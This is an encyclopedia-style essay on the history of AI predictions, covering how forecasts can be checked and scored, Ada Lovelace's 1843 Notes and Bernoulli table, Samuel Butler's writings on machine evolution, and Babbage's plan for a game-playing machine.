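# Predictions of artificial intelligence since Ada Lovelace, and how they fared

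## What a prediction of AI claims, and how it can be checked

Predictions of artificial intelligence (AI) are statements about whether, how and when machines will think, or do the work that people do by thinking. They are older than the computer. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a calculating machine that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished, and considered what it could and could not do. Novelists, engineers and philosophers returned to the subject over the following century. Since about 1950 many researchers have also predicted when AI will arrive, but they have never agreed on a date. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, reviewed this literature and found confident predictions at every point between "impossible" and "just around the corner".

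Some of these predictions came true, some failed, and many are too vague to judge. Telling them apart requires a few tools, mostly from the philosophy of science and weather forecasting.

### Possibility, method and date

Writers on AI often fail to distinguish three claims: that a thinking machine is possible, that a particular method will produce one, and that one will exist by a particular date. A person can believe one of these without believing all three. Someone may think a machine could in principle do whatever a brain does, because the brain is a physical system, and still expect nobody to build one for 500 years. Someone else may be sure that scanning a brain and simulating it on a computer would produce a thinking machine, but have no idea when anyone will pay for it.

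The claim that a thinking machine can exist is very safe from refutation. The philosopher of science Karl Popper (1902–1994) emphasized that no observation can show a bare statement of existence to be false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example "unicorns exist". A person who fails to find a unicorn in one place has not ruled out finding one elsewhere. The claim about thinking machines is safer still, since seventy years of failed attempts do not refute it and it could be true even if nobody ever built one.

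By contrast, a single genuine counterexample refutes a denial such as "No machine can do X", but no amount of waiting proves it. The denial has the same form as "there is no perpetual motion machine", the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. It could be refuted at any time, but nobody can name the date beforehand. People can also dispute whether a counterexample is genuine. Popper compared the decision to accept an observation to a jury's verdict, and someone who holds that no machine can be creative might argue that a machine's sonnet doesn't show creativity.

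Some denials of AI rule out very little. Armstrong and Sotala discuss Bruce Edmonds's 2008 argument that no intelligence can do better than average in every possible circumstance. This still allows for a program that outperforms every human in every situation a human will ever meet. Some versions of the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room argument, which holds that running a program is not the same as understanding, arguably have no observable consequences, because even a machine with perfectly human behavior would not refute them.

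A claim about a method can fail, but slowly, and rarely to everyone's satisfaction. Testing it always depends on other assumptions, such as that the computer is fast enough and that the money lasts, so when the program disappoints, its builders can blame the computer. Popper objected to such defenses only when they led to no new prediction. Astronomers who saw Uranus stray from its predicted path, for example, kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They calculated where the planet must be, and so found Neptune in 1846. By Popper's standard, "the method needs a computer a thousand times faster" is a fair reply if the speaker also says what the faster computer will do.

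A date rules out most of these ways to avoid being proved wrong. Anyone can check "A machine will do X by the end of 2000" on January 1, 2001. A statement of this kind, which gives a date for human-level AI or a probability of reaching it by a date, is a timeline prediction. Of the three claims, only this one can fail on a day known in advance, and even then only if people agree on what X was.

### What "AI" has named

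Forecasters have often meant different things by "AI". Some meant a machine that does one task thought to need intelligence, such as playing chess at a champion's level. Others meant a machine with human ability in every area, or one well beyond any human. A forecast can be right under one of these definitions and wrong by decades under another.

Most predictions that give a date are about human-level AI, a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work a person can. This is now called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Surveys of researchers use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), usually for a higher standard, which is unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An older survey defined HLMI less strictly, as machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

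*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the policy research organization RAND, lists eight definitions of AGI in current use. OpenAI's charter defines it in terms of "most economically valuable work". Under another definition, a system must match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, and under a third, it must change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A fourth gives a system a percentage score by comparing it with a well-educated adult across ten areas of mental ability; OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and the later GPT-5 57%. Even specialists can confuse such definitions. Sarma and colleagues at one point quote the less demanding definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) while discussing a survey that used the more demanding one.

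The wording of a question can change the predicted date by decades. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. For "full automation of labor", which sounds like nearly the same event, they gave a 50% chance by 2116.

Sarma and colleagues also distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when it is widely used, and when it affects society. Electric power took two to four decades to show up in the productivity of American manufacturing. An engineer who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

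In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era". According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither of them gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Their remarks therefore can't establish whether a forecast of "AGI by 2026" was correct. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) describes AGI as a term once confined to technical papers, whose meaning has since shifted. Naming a test helps, but its conditions matter too. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests.

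### From a loose sentence to a checkable one

Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, in *Using Inferred Probabilities to Measure the Accuracy of Imprecise Forecasts*, give two requirements for scoring a forecast. The event must be defined well enough that people can settle whether it occurred, and the forecaster must state a probability as a number. Long-range forecasts regularly fail both. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed old ones for a grant-making foundation. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check. A 1964 forecast that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is harder to check, because it is unclear whether a chess program would count, or a machine that did well on IQ tests and could do nothing else.

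Judging a forecaster's record also requires knowing how confident they were in each prediction. Someone whose predictions come true half the time has done well if they were 50% sure of each, but poorly if they were 90% sure. Most of the forecasters Muehlhauser studied gave no level of confidence, or used words such as "likely", which different people take to mean very different probabilities.

A reader can still recover something from a loose sentence by asking when its speaker must think AI more likely than not. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a research group's edited collection of past predictions, rests on this question. Applied to sentences spoken in 2026, it gives:

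| Sentence | AI less likely than not until | AI more likely than not from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "AI will arrive in about twenty years" | 2046 | 2046 |
| "There will be no AI by 2050" | 2050 | nothing implied |
| "There will be AI by 2050" | nothing implied | 2050 |

A prediction that AI will arrive in "about twenty years" gives both a rough earliest date and a rough latest date. "No AI by 2050" gives only an earliest date. The speaker may expect AI in 2051, in 2500 or never, so it is a mistake to record this as a prediction of AI in 2050 or soon after. "AI by 2050" gives only a latest date, and someone who expects AI in 2030 will still answer yes when an interviewer asks whether it will arrive by 2050.

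Other phrases are hard to interpret by any rule. Armstrong reduced a large set of predictions to one date each, taking the midpoint whenever a predictor gave a range. He then had to decide whether "within thirty years" was a range or an end date. For a prediction made in 2026, the first reading gives 2041 and the second gives 2056. AI Impacts similarly notes that people who say "in about 100 years" and people who say "within about 100 years" probably do not disagree by fifty years, though a midpoint rule can make it look as if they do.

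Such readings are attempts to recover the median forecast. For one forecaster, this is the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. For a group, it is the middle answer when the answers are put in order. "AI in about twenty years" gives a median of 2046. "No AI by 2050" gives a median somewhere after 2050, or none if the speaker thinks AI will probably never come. A median doesn't show how likely the event is to happen by other dates. Two people with a median of 2046 would prepare quite differently for the next few years if one gave AI a 5% chance of arriving by 2030 and the other gave it 35%.

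A full repair of the loose sentence would read: "There is a 50% chance that by December 31, 2046 a machine will pass this test, under these conditions." The drawback is that if 2046 ends without such a machine, the forecaster was not simply wrong, because they gave that outcome an even chance. The forecast can be scored on its due date, but it can't pass or fail as a flat promise would.

### Scoring a probability

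The usual score comes from the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that would not tempt forecasters to say something other than what they believed. The Brier score, in its modern form, is the squared gap between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

(*p* − *o*)²

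A lower score is better. Suppose three people forecast an event, and it happens. The one who gave it 10% scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, the one who gave it 50% scores 0.25, and the one who gave it 90% scores 0.01. Scores are averaged over many forecasts. Someone who always answers 50% averages 0.25, so a forecaster with a higher average did worse than someone who claimed no knowledge.

Because the score squares the gap between forecast and outcome, forecasters can expect the lowest, and so best, score by stating the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes that rain has a 70% chance can expect an average score of 0.21 by saying so, 0.25 by saying 50%, and 0.30 by saying 100%.

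Brier's original version adds up the gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the modern figure. In his worked example, ten forecasts scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who had said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. That comparison matters more than the score alone, because anyone can get a low score by choosing easy questions, such as Muehlhauser's example of whether the world will have more than five billion people in ten years. Past weather provides a baseline for rain forecasts, but forecasts of human-level AI have no such baseline because there are no past arrivals to count.

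People who predict AI also get little practice. Brier's colleagues forecast the weather for six-hour periods and soon learned how they had done. Someone who predicts AI in twenty years has to wait twenty years for a single result. According to research on expertise cited by Armstrong and Sotala, quick feedback is one of the main conditions for good judgment.

### Forecasts that have not come due

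Even well-stated forecasts can mislead someone who scores them too early. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated events a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2036, and that 50 of them do happen, spread evenly over the ten years. At the end of 2031, 25 events have happened. A historian scores only those 25, because the other 75 still have five years to run, and every event scored is therefore one that happened. A rival who gave every event a 90% chance looks much better, with a score of 0.01 against 0.25 (lower is better). When all 100 events are settled five years later, the rival's average is 0.41 and the first forecaster's is still 0.25.

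Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, named this effect and looked for it in data from Metaculus, a website where the public makes forecasts. In August 2024 the site had 2,018 settled yes-or-no questions, of which 35 had settled before their due dates because the event had already happened. Including those 35 raised the rate at which events occurred, at a given forecast probability, by 1.47 percentage points. The remedy is to score only forecasts whose due date has passed, even if that means leaving out some results that are already known. Better still, forecasters can give a probability for each year, so that part of the forecast comes due every year. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) warns that sorting forecasts by how long the event took to happen brings the bias back, even for a perfect forecaster.

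This bias affects lists of AI milestones. A historian who judges forecasts about 2030 by counting only the milestones machines have already reached will conclude that the forecasters were too cautious.

Predictions of human-level AI have the opposite problem, because they give many dates for a single event. Until it happens, anyone who predicted it by a date now past was wrong, anyone who said it would not arrive by then was right, and predictions for later dates, such as 2040, can't be scored. A long run of failures therefore discredits people who named early dates much more than those who named late ones. The failures are also not separate pieces of evidence, since they all result from the same event not having happened. Sarma and colleagues, writing before the announcements of September 2026, say that the field has no resolved forecasts of AGI. That is slightly too strong, since a promise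 of AGI by 1985 was resolved in 1985, but no prediction of its arrival had come true when they wrote.

To assess a prediction of AI, we need to know what the person claimed, on what grounds, and what happened. The claim may be that AI can reach some target, that a particular method will reach it, or that it will be reached by a certain date. Armstrong and Sotala found that predictors relied on causal models, extrapolated trends, comparisons with other technologies, philosophical arguments and, quite often, only their own authority. These grounds should be judged separately from the outcome, because a lucky guess and a sound argument can produce the same date. People have checked outcomes surprisingly rarely. Muehlhauser found no sign that the people behind even the best-known long-range forecasting studies had ever gone back to check how their forecasts fared.

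## What Ada Lovelace wrote about the Analytical Engine, 1842–1843

Histories of AI often begin with Lovelace, mostly because she wrote that the Analytical Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". She was describing one particular machine, late in a long account of how much it could do, but later readers took the sentence as a denial that any machine could think.

### A machine on paper

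Charles Babbage (1791–1871) first designed a simpler machine, the Difference Engine, which could only add. Addition is enough to produce many mathematical tables. For example, the squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 differ by 3, 5, 7 and 9, and those differences always grow by 2. A machine can therefore produce each new square by adding 2 to the last difference and then adding the result to the last square. *Introduction to Ada Lovelace's Translation* (Green, 2000) reports that the British government spent £17,000 on the project over more than a decade and never got a complete engine.

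By 1833 Babbage had the idea for the Analytical Engine, a machine that could evaluate any formula. *How Charles Babbage Invented the Computer* (Rojas, 2023) traces its design through the surviving drawings. Babbage kept revising it until 1846, took it up again in 1857, and never seriously tried to build the whole machine. It would have run on steam and filled a factory, according to the History of Science Museum's *Imagining AI* (2022).

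Two texts published together in 1843 explain how the Analytical Engine was to work: Luigi Menabrea's *Sketch of the Analytical Engine Invented by Charles Babbage*, which Lovelace translated from French, and her own *Notes by the Translator*. Its two main parts, the store and the mill, were separate, as memory and processor still are in computers. The store held numbers, each on a column of discs with the digits 0 to 9 around their edges, like an odometer stood on end. Lovelace expected at least two hundred columns, and Menabrea expected each to hold forty digits. The mill did the arithmetic. To add two numbers, the engine moved them from their columns to the mill, then moved the sum to a third column.

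Babbage adapted the engine's punched-card controls from the Jacquard loom, which wove patterned silk by pressing cards against a bundle of rods, so that the holes determined which threads rose. In the engine, an operation card set the mill to add, subtract, multiply or divide. Variable cards determined which columns supplied the numbers and which column received the result. The operator could reuse a formula's cards with any values on the columns.

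The engine could also reuse cards. They hung in a chain over a prism, and turning the prism backwards brought used cards round again. Menabrea explained how a counter would end the repetition. To compute 5 × 2³, the engine sets the counter to 2, multiplies 2 by 2, and lowers the counter to 1. It then multiplies the 4 by 2 to get 8, the counter drops to 0, and the next cards carry out the last step, 5 × 8 = 40. A larger exponent needs a higher starting count but no extra operation cards. Lovelace worked out that eliminating nine unknowns from ten equations would mean going through the same three operations 330 times, using only three operation cards.

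The engine could also follow different instructions depending on a result. If a subtraction left zero, it could use one set of cards, and otherwise another. If a quantity passed through zero or infinity and nobody had prepared cards for that case, the engine would ring a bell and stop until its attendant restarted it. Because it could repeat operations and select between them, it was in design a general-purpose computer, though a slow one. Babbage believed it could multiply two twenty-digit numbers in three minutes.

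### How a translation acquired seven notes

Babbage lectured on the engine in Turin in 1840. Menabrea, a young military engineer who later became prime minister of Italy, published an account of the lectures in October 1842. The next month Babbage met the British prime minister, Sir Robert Peel, and spent more of the meeting attacking the government than describing his new machine. Peel withdrew support in March 1843.

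*Lovelace and Babbage and the Creation of the 1843 "Notes"* (Fuegi and Francis, 2003) uses surviving letters to trace how the translation and notes came about. Charles Wheatstone, an inventor of the telegraph and a friend of both Lovelace and Babbage, thought an English translation of Menabrea's paper might help Babbage's cause. Lovelace, then 27, read French well and had known Babbage since she was 17. When she showed him her translation, he asked why she had not written a paper of her own, then suggested she add notes. The translation takes up 25 pages and the notes, lettered A to G, another 41. Notes B to F mostly explain the columns, the cards and the grouping of repeated operations. The passages that matter for AI are in Notes A and G.

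The volume came out in late August 1843. Lovelace wanted it to help get the engine built, so the Notes are partly advocacy, and her praise of the machine may be overstated.

### Operations on things other than number

Lovelace's boldest idea, in Note A, was that the engine "might act upon other things besides number". She defined an operation as "any process which alters the mutual relation of two or more things", and remarked that this covered every subject in the universe, with arithmetic as just one case. In the engine, the cards that determined the operations were separate from the columns that held the numbers. Lovelace reasoned that the mechanism might therefore work on other things if the science of operations could express the basic relations among them and if they suited the engine's notation and mechanism.

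Lovelace suggested that if the relations between pitched sounds could be expressed in a form the engine could work on, "the engine might compose elaborate and scientific pieces of music". She did not explain how, but one way would be to number the keys of a piano from left to right. Moving a tune up by a fifth then means adding seven to every number, and turning it upside down means subtracting every number from a fixed one. A rule about which note may follow which becomes a condition on the difference between two numbers. The engine could have handled all of this once someone had supplied the rules.

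Computers did eventually compose music, and this passage has held up better than any other in the Notes. But it is a modest prediction, because it begins with "Supposing" and Lovelace did not claim that anyone would ever make a machine compose.

Doron Swade, a historian of Babbage's machines whom Fuegi and Francis interviewed, thinks this passage marks the move from calculation to computation. In his view, Babbage's machines handled numbers as quantities, and Lovelace saw that a number could stand for something else, such as a letter or a musical note. Green reports that the biographer Dorothy Stein, however, argued that the engine in the Notes could not do algebra, even though Lovelace wrote that it "weaves algebraical patterns just as the Jacquard-loom weaves flowers and leaves". Babbage had thought since 1836 that a machine might do algebra, but had never worked out the details.

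Stein's objection to the Notes as a description of Babbage's design is a good one. Lovelace partly conceded it in Note E, where she wrote that printing results in letters would need extra mechanism and did not seem worth the complication. The objection is weaker against the music example, which needs only numbers that stand for musical notes.

### The Bernoulli numbers, worked with small cases

Lovelace ended Note G with a long example, the computation of the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in many series and follows no obvious pattern. Menabrea had suggested punching these numbers on cards so that the engine would not have to compute them. Lovelace wanted them to be computed by the engine "without having been worked out by human head or hands first", as she wrote in a letter to Babbage.

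The numbers come from this series, where *e* is the base of natural logarithms:

*x*/(*e*ˣ − 1) = 1 − *x*/2 + B₁*x*²/2 + B₃*x*⁴/(2·3·4) + B₅*x*⁶/(2·3·4·5·6) + …

(Modern books call her B₁, B₃, B₅ and B₇ B₂, B₄, B₆ and B₈.) Multiplying both sides by (*e*ˣ − 1)/*x*, which is the series 1 + *x*/2 + *x*²/(2·3) + …, turns the left side into 1 and the right side into 1 plus terms in *x*, *x*² and so on. Since the two sides must agree for every *x*, the coefficient of each of those terms is zero. The coefficient of *x*², for instance, is B₁/2 − 1/4 + 1/6, so B₁ is 1/6.

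The even powers of *x* give the equation that Lovelace used, which Igalia's *Lovelace's program for Bernouilli numbers* restates in modern notation. For any whole number *n*,

0 = A₀ + A₁B₁ + A₃B₃ + … + B₂ₙ₋₁

where A₀ = −½ × (2*n* − 1)/(2*n* + 1), A₁ = 2*n*/2, A₃ = 2*n*(2*n* − 1)(2*n* − 2)/(2·3·4), and the later A's continue the pattern. Each equation contains only one Bernoulli number that the earlier equations have not already given.

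With *n* = 1 the equation is −1/6 + B₁ = 0, so B₁ = 1/6. With *n* = 2 it is −3/10 + 2 × 1/6 + B₃ = 0, or −3/10 + 1/3 + B₃ = 0, so B₃ = −1/30. The next two work the same way:

| *n* | A₀ | Terms from earlier Bernoulli numbers | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −1/6 | none | B₁ = 1/6 |
| 2 | −3/10 | 2 × 1/6 = 1/3 | B₃ = −1/30 |
| 3 | −5/14 | 3 × 1/6 − 5 × 1/30 = 1/3 | B₅ = 1/42 |
| 4 | −7/18 | 4 × 1/6 − 14 × 1/30 + 28/3 × 1/42 = 19/45 | B₇ = −1/30 |

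Lovelace's published table covers the last row in 25 numbered operations. Before the first operation, the columns hold 1, 2, *n* = 4 and the three earlier Bernoulli numbers. Operation 1 multiplies 2 by 4 and puts the 8 on three columns at once. Operations 2 to 6 calculate A₀. The engine subtracts 1 from one 8 and adds 1 to another, divides the resulting 7 by 9, halves the quotient and changes its sign to get −7/18. Operation 7 subtracts 1 from *n* and leaves 3. If *n* had been 1, operation 7 would have left 0, and the engine would already have calculated the answer.

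Operations 8 to 12 add the term with B₁ and reduce the count to 2. Operations 13 to 23 build A₃, multiply it by B₃, add the product to the running total and reduce the count to 1. The engine then repeats those eleven operations for the next term, which uses B₅, and the count reaches 0. Operations 24 and 25 store the result and raise *n* to 5 for the next number. Lovelace pointed out that the same 25 operation cards would work for every later Bernoulli number.

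Operation 4 in the printed table divides 9 by 7 when it should divide 7 by 9. An engine that followed the table from the start would have calculated B₁ as 3/2, and every later number would also have been wrong. The error looks like a slip by the writer or the typesetter rather than a misunderstanding, because the same row gives the correct fraction in its results column. Lovelace had warned in Note A that even if the mechanism never failed, "the cards may give it wrong orders".

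The University of Oxford's *Ada Lovelace* (2020), which recreates the method in a modern programming language, also corrects operation 24. As printed, the operation stores the total without reversing its sign, which gives 1/30 for B₇ instead of −1/30. Lovelace had told her readers that the table ignored signs. With the necessary corrections, the method works. 101 Computing's *Ada Lovelace and the First Computer Algorithm* turns the table into cards for a simulated Analytical Engine, which gives −0.033333333336, very close to −1/30.

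The University of Oxford page describes the table as more of a trace than a program listing. It records what happens on each column in one case and leaves the reader to work out the general procedure. Swade, quoted in Plus' *Analysing Ada continued*, calls it "algorithmic intention". The table also lacks a condition for repeating operations 13 to 23, which the Oxford programmers had to supply. Lovelace came close to giving one in her text, where she explained that one column always determines, by a subtraction, which of two courses follows.

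### Who worked it out

Lovelace did not write the first program if Babbage's own sketches count. Rojas (2023), in *The First Computer Program*, describes one that Babbage dated August 4, 1837. It solves two equations with two unknowns and is one of 26 coding examples that Babbage wrote between 1836 and 1841. Misa (2022), in *Comment on "Was Ada Lovelace Actually the First Programmer?"*, thinks the title "first programmer" is anachronistic, since nobody spoke of programming a computer until decades later. It is harder to determine who devised the Bernoulli table.

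In his 1864 autobiography, quoted in *An Enchantress of Number?* (Rice, 2024), Babbage wrote that he had worked out the algebra for the Bernoulli numbers "to save Lady Lovelace the trouble", and that she sent it back after finding "a grave mistake" in it. In this account, Babbage did the algebra but Lovelace understood it well enough to correct him, so both sides can cite it.

In a letter of July 1843, Lovelace asked Babbage for something about the Bernoulli numbers to put in a note: "Give me the necessary data and formulae." In other letters that month she told him that she was "doggedly attacking" all the ways of deducing the numbers, and that he would admire her table and diagram, which she had drawn in pencil and her husband was inking over. On July 4 she corrected the count of variable cards for operations 13 to 23, writing that "you and I between us have made a mess of it".

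Fuegi and Francis date Lovelace's request for formulas to July 10, but the work can hardly have begun then, because by their own dating she was already discussing the table's repeated operations on July 4. The letters suggest that Babbage supplied formulas and answered questions about the machine while Lovelace worked out the table. But the two often met in London that summer, and the letters cannot show how much they settled in person.

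Several historians have nevertheless given Lovelace little or no credit. Anthony Hyman, Babbage's biographer, wrote in 1982 that she was about the third or fourth person to write simple programs, and that hers were student exercises done under Babbage's guidance. Allan Bromley, the first person to decipher Babbage's drawings, concluded in 1990 that there was no evidence she had ever prepared a program, and that her letters to Babbage showed she lacked the knowledge to do so. Bromley's conclusion is hard to reconcile with the letters about the table. Bruce Collier, another historian of Babbage's machines, called her "the most overrated figure in the history of computing".

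Stein's evidence against Lovelace comes from earlier letters. In 1835 Lovelace told the scientist Mary Somerville that she could not derive one trigonometric formula from another, which a modern student does by substituting a negative angle. Her letters of 1840 and 1841 to her tutor, the mathematician Augustus De Morgan, contain mistakes in algebra.

Rice answers the first point by looking at Lovelace's textbook, which dated from 1800 and had no negative angles and hardly any algebra. Rice, Christopher Hollings and Ursula Martin also studied her correspondence with De Morgan, of which 66 letters survive, according to CMS Notes. They found that in about eighteen months she covered much of what a university course then contained, and first met the Bernoulli numbers. De Morgan wrote in 1844 that a young man who had shown such powers before going to Cambridge would have become an original mathematician,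 "perhaps of first-rate eminence". This evidence answers the charge that she could not have understood Note G, but it does not prove that she wrote all of it.

Based on the archives, Misa credits Lovelace with the step-by-step method. In an earlier survey of the dispute, he called the Notes the product of "an intense intellectual collaboration". That seems about right for the Bernoulli table.

The general idea in Note A is more clearly Lovelace's. She wrote that she did not know whether Babbage had ever seen his machine this way, but that the view had "forcibly occurred to ourselves" (scholars then used the plural for "I"). Babbage read the note in manuscript, and on July 2 he told her that he was reluctant even to return so "admirable and philosophic" a view of the engine and asked her not to alter it.

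### "No pretensions whatever to originate anything"

The famous sentence comes near the start of Note G, just after a warning about exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. Lovelace wrote that people considering a new subject tend "first, to overrate what we find to be already interesting or remarkable" and then, when they discover that they expected too much, "by a sort of natural reaction, to undervalue the true state of the case". She tried to prevent both mistakes in the passage that follows.

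Lovelace warned against overrating the engine. She wrote that it had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". It could follow mathematical analysis, but it had "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths". She saw its job as helping people use what they already knew.

Menabrea had written much the same the year before, in a passage Lovelace translated: "the machine is not a thinking being, but simply an automaton". He said this was why the engine could not work by trial and guesswork. Even division gave Babbage trouble, because the usual method on paper involves guessing a digit and checking it.

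When Lovelace wrote that the engine could not "originate" anything, she meant that it could not discover a mathematical relation that people had not already put on its cards. She cannot have meant that it would never produce anything new, because her own example was meant to yield numbers that nobody had worked out first, and she had already imagined the engine composing music. In Note F she suggested making up arbitrary laws for it to follow, which could lead to results "we might not otherwise have thought of", though she expected little practical use from this. The History of Science Museum sets her sentence beside modern AI programs, whose results their programmers could never have predicted. Unpredicted results would not have troubled her, but a machine that found its own methods would have gone beyond what she thought the engine could do.

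Lovelace's statement that the engine can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform" is also less restrictive than it sounds, because the engine could do more as people learned to describe more tasks exactly. She wrote in Note A that the engine's powers need be bounded only by our own knowledge of the laws of analysis.

Lovelace warned against undervaluing the engine, arguing that it might advance science indirectly. Mathematicians would have to rearrange their formulas to prepare problems for it, which would throw new light on familiar subjects and might change the theory itself. She called this "somewhat speculative". In Note F she had described a more direct benefit. Some calculations were too long to be practical, and careful people had failed to get others right. Astronomers had calculated about 295 terms describing irregularities in the moon's motion, but their results disagreed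 on the sign of 14, and only 101 of the rest matched exactly. She wrote that the engine would entirely remove such errors of calculation.

Later writers turned the passage into a general argument, now known as Lovelace's objection, that machines can only do what people know how to order them to do, and so originate nothing. Alan Turing presented it this way in 1950 and tried to answer it. Lovelace was writing only about the Analytical Engine, and she did not think reasoning alone could settle how far even that machine could follow analysis. She thought only "the actual existence of the engine" and experience of its results could satisfy everyone.

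### No thinking machine and no date

Thinking machines come up only in passing in the Notes. In Note A, to stress how new the engine was, Lovelace wrote that, as far as she knew, nobody had ever proposed anything like it as something that could really be built, and that the same was true of "the idea of a thinking or of a reasoning machine". She neither predicted that anyone would build a thinking machine nor claimed that nobody could. (Babbage himself later considered a machine that could play games of skill.)

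In an 1844 letter, Lovelace wrote that she hoped to work out a mathematics of the nervous system. She meant to describe thought, not to build a machine that could think, and nothing came of the plan. According to Green, she also had a related idea for experiments on the nervous system's electrical activity. That October she asked the physicist Michael Faraday to help her repeat all his experiments so that she could learn his methods, but he declined because of his health. She never published another paper, and died in 1852 at 36.

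Lovelace gave no dates in the Notes for her predictions or for the completion of the engine. She hoped that her generation would know Babbage's inventions through more than "pen, ink and paper", and that no other country would finish them first. To people who doubted that such complicated machinery could work, she replied that the finished part of the Difference Engine did work, and that the Analytical Engine would in many respects be simpler to build.

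In private she was less hopeful. On August 14, 1843, she offered to find Babbage a plan for financing and managing the engine's construction "in the course of a year or two", if he would leave the business to others and keep to the engineering. The next day she told her mother that, after three months of working with him, she scarcely expected him ever to finish the engine "unless someone really exercises a strong co-ercive influence over him". Babbage refused her conditions, and the engine was still unbuilt when he died in 1871.

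## Thinking machines foreseen before the computer, 1863–1945

While the Analytical Engine remained unbuilt, other people were already arguing about what machines might become. Later writers on AI defended several positions that date from this period, including that machines will overtake people because they improve faster, and that progress is speeding up towards a date someone can calculate.

### Butler on the evolution of machines

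In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who had recently read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Butler treated machines as a third kingdom of life beside animals and plants. He compared the lever, which he treated as their earliest ancestor, with the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, then the largest ship in the world. Machines had advanced with "gigantic strides", he wrote, while animals and plants had changed slowly.

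Butler then argued that people were building their own successors as the dominant species. People kept giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and he thought this power would eventually do for machines what intellect had done for humans. He expected machines to keep people much as people keep horses and dogs, because machines would still need people to feed and repair them. He gave no date but called this outcome simply a question of time. He ended by demanding war to the death against every machine, and added that if people could no longer live without machines, their servitude had already begun.

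Butler expanded the letter in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a country whose people have destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years. A scholar's treatise persuaded them, and Butler includes long extracts from it. The scholar argues that machines could still become conscious, since higher animals developed from creatures like the mollusc, which has little consciousness. To the objection that machines cannot reproduce without people, he replies that red clover needs bumblebees to reproduce, yet nobody concludes that it has no reproductive system. He adds that conscious creatures have had perhaps twenty million years to develop, while machines have come this far in a thousand. He says people will keep improving machines because those who invent better ones prosper and those who use inferior ones are ruined.

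The comparison of speeds is the weak point in Butler's argument. Ships' engines had become larger and more powerful, but he had no example of a machine that had become better at thinking, so he was extrapolating from size and power to thinking ability. People also choose which machines to copy, which should favor useful machines over domineering ones. The scholar replies that people come to depend on machines because they are useful.

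Butler did not hold to the argument. In "Lucubratio Ebria", an 1865 article reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces* (Butler, 1914), he described machines as extra limbs people had added to their bodies, so that a better machine makes a better-equipped human. *Erewhon* also includes this view. Reviewers took its machine chapters as mockery of Darwin, which Butler denied in the preface to the second edition. He called the chapters an example of the "specious misuse of analogy", aimed at a different book that he would not name, probably Bishop Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion*. He seems to have wanted an argument that readers would find absurd but hard to refute, though later writers have argued most of its steps in earnest.

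### Babbage's plan for a machine to play games

In his 1864 autobiography, Babbage wrote that he had asked people of all ages and classes whether games of skill required human reason. Almost all said yes, and some argued that otherwise an automaton could play them, which Babbage thought was possible.

Babbage argued that a machine able to find the best move in any position could play an entire game, because the opponent's reply only produces another position. At each turn, the machine would first check whether it had already lost or won, and then whether it could win on this move. If it couldn't, it would check whether the opponent could win on the next move and whether it could prevent that. If there was no immediate danger, it would search for a move that created two ways of winning at once. If there was no such move, it would have to look three or more moves ahead.

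This is a sound outline of a game-playing program, but Babbage badly underestimated the last step. He allowed a hundred moves a side for the longest game of chess and concluded that the Analytical Engine's possible combinations far exceeded what chess required. The difficulty lies in the number of lines of play the machine must examine. If each player has about 30 legal moves, looking three moves ahead for both sides means examining 30⁶ sequences, or 729 million. At one sequence a second, much faster than Babbage's engine could have worked, a single move would take 23 years. Researchers later called this rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger the combinatorial explosion.

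Babbage planned to start with tic-tac-toe. When two moves were equally good, the machine would make one if it had won an even number of games and the other if it had won an odd number. Its play would seem unpredictable to an opponent, though nothing was left to chance. He hoped to exhibit the machine, with model children who clapped or cried at the result, and spend the profits on the Analytical Engine. He gave up the idea after learning that the most profitable exhibition in years had been the dwarf General Tom Thumb.

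### Logic machines and what Peirce thought they lacked

The English economist and logician William Stanley Jevons built a logic machine and described it to the Royal Society in 1870. The user typed premises on a keyboard like a small piano's. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce explained how the machine worked in *Logical Machines* (1887).

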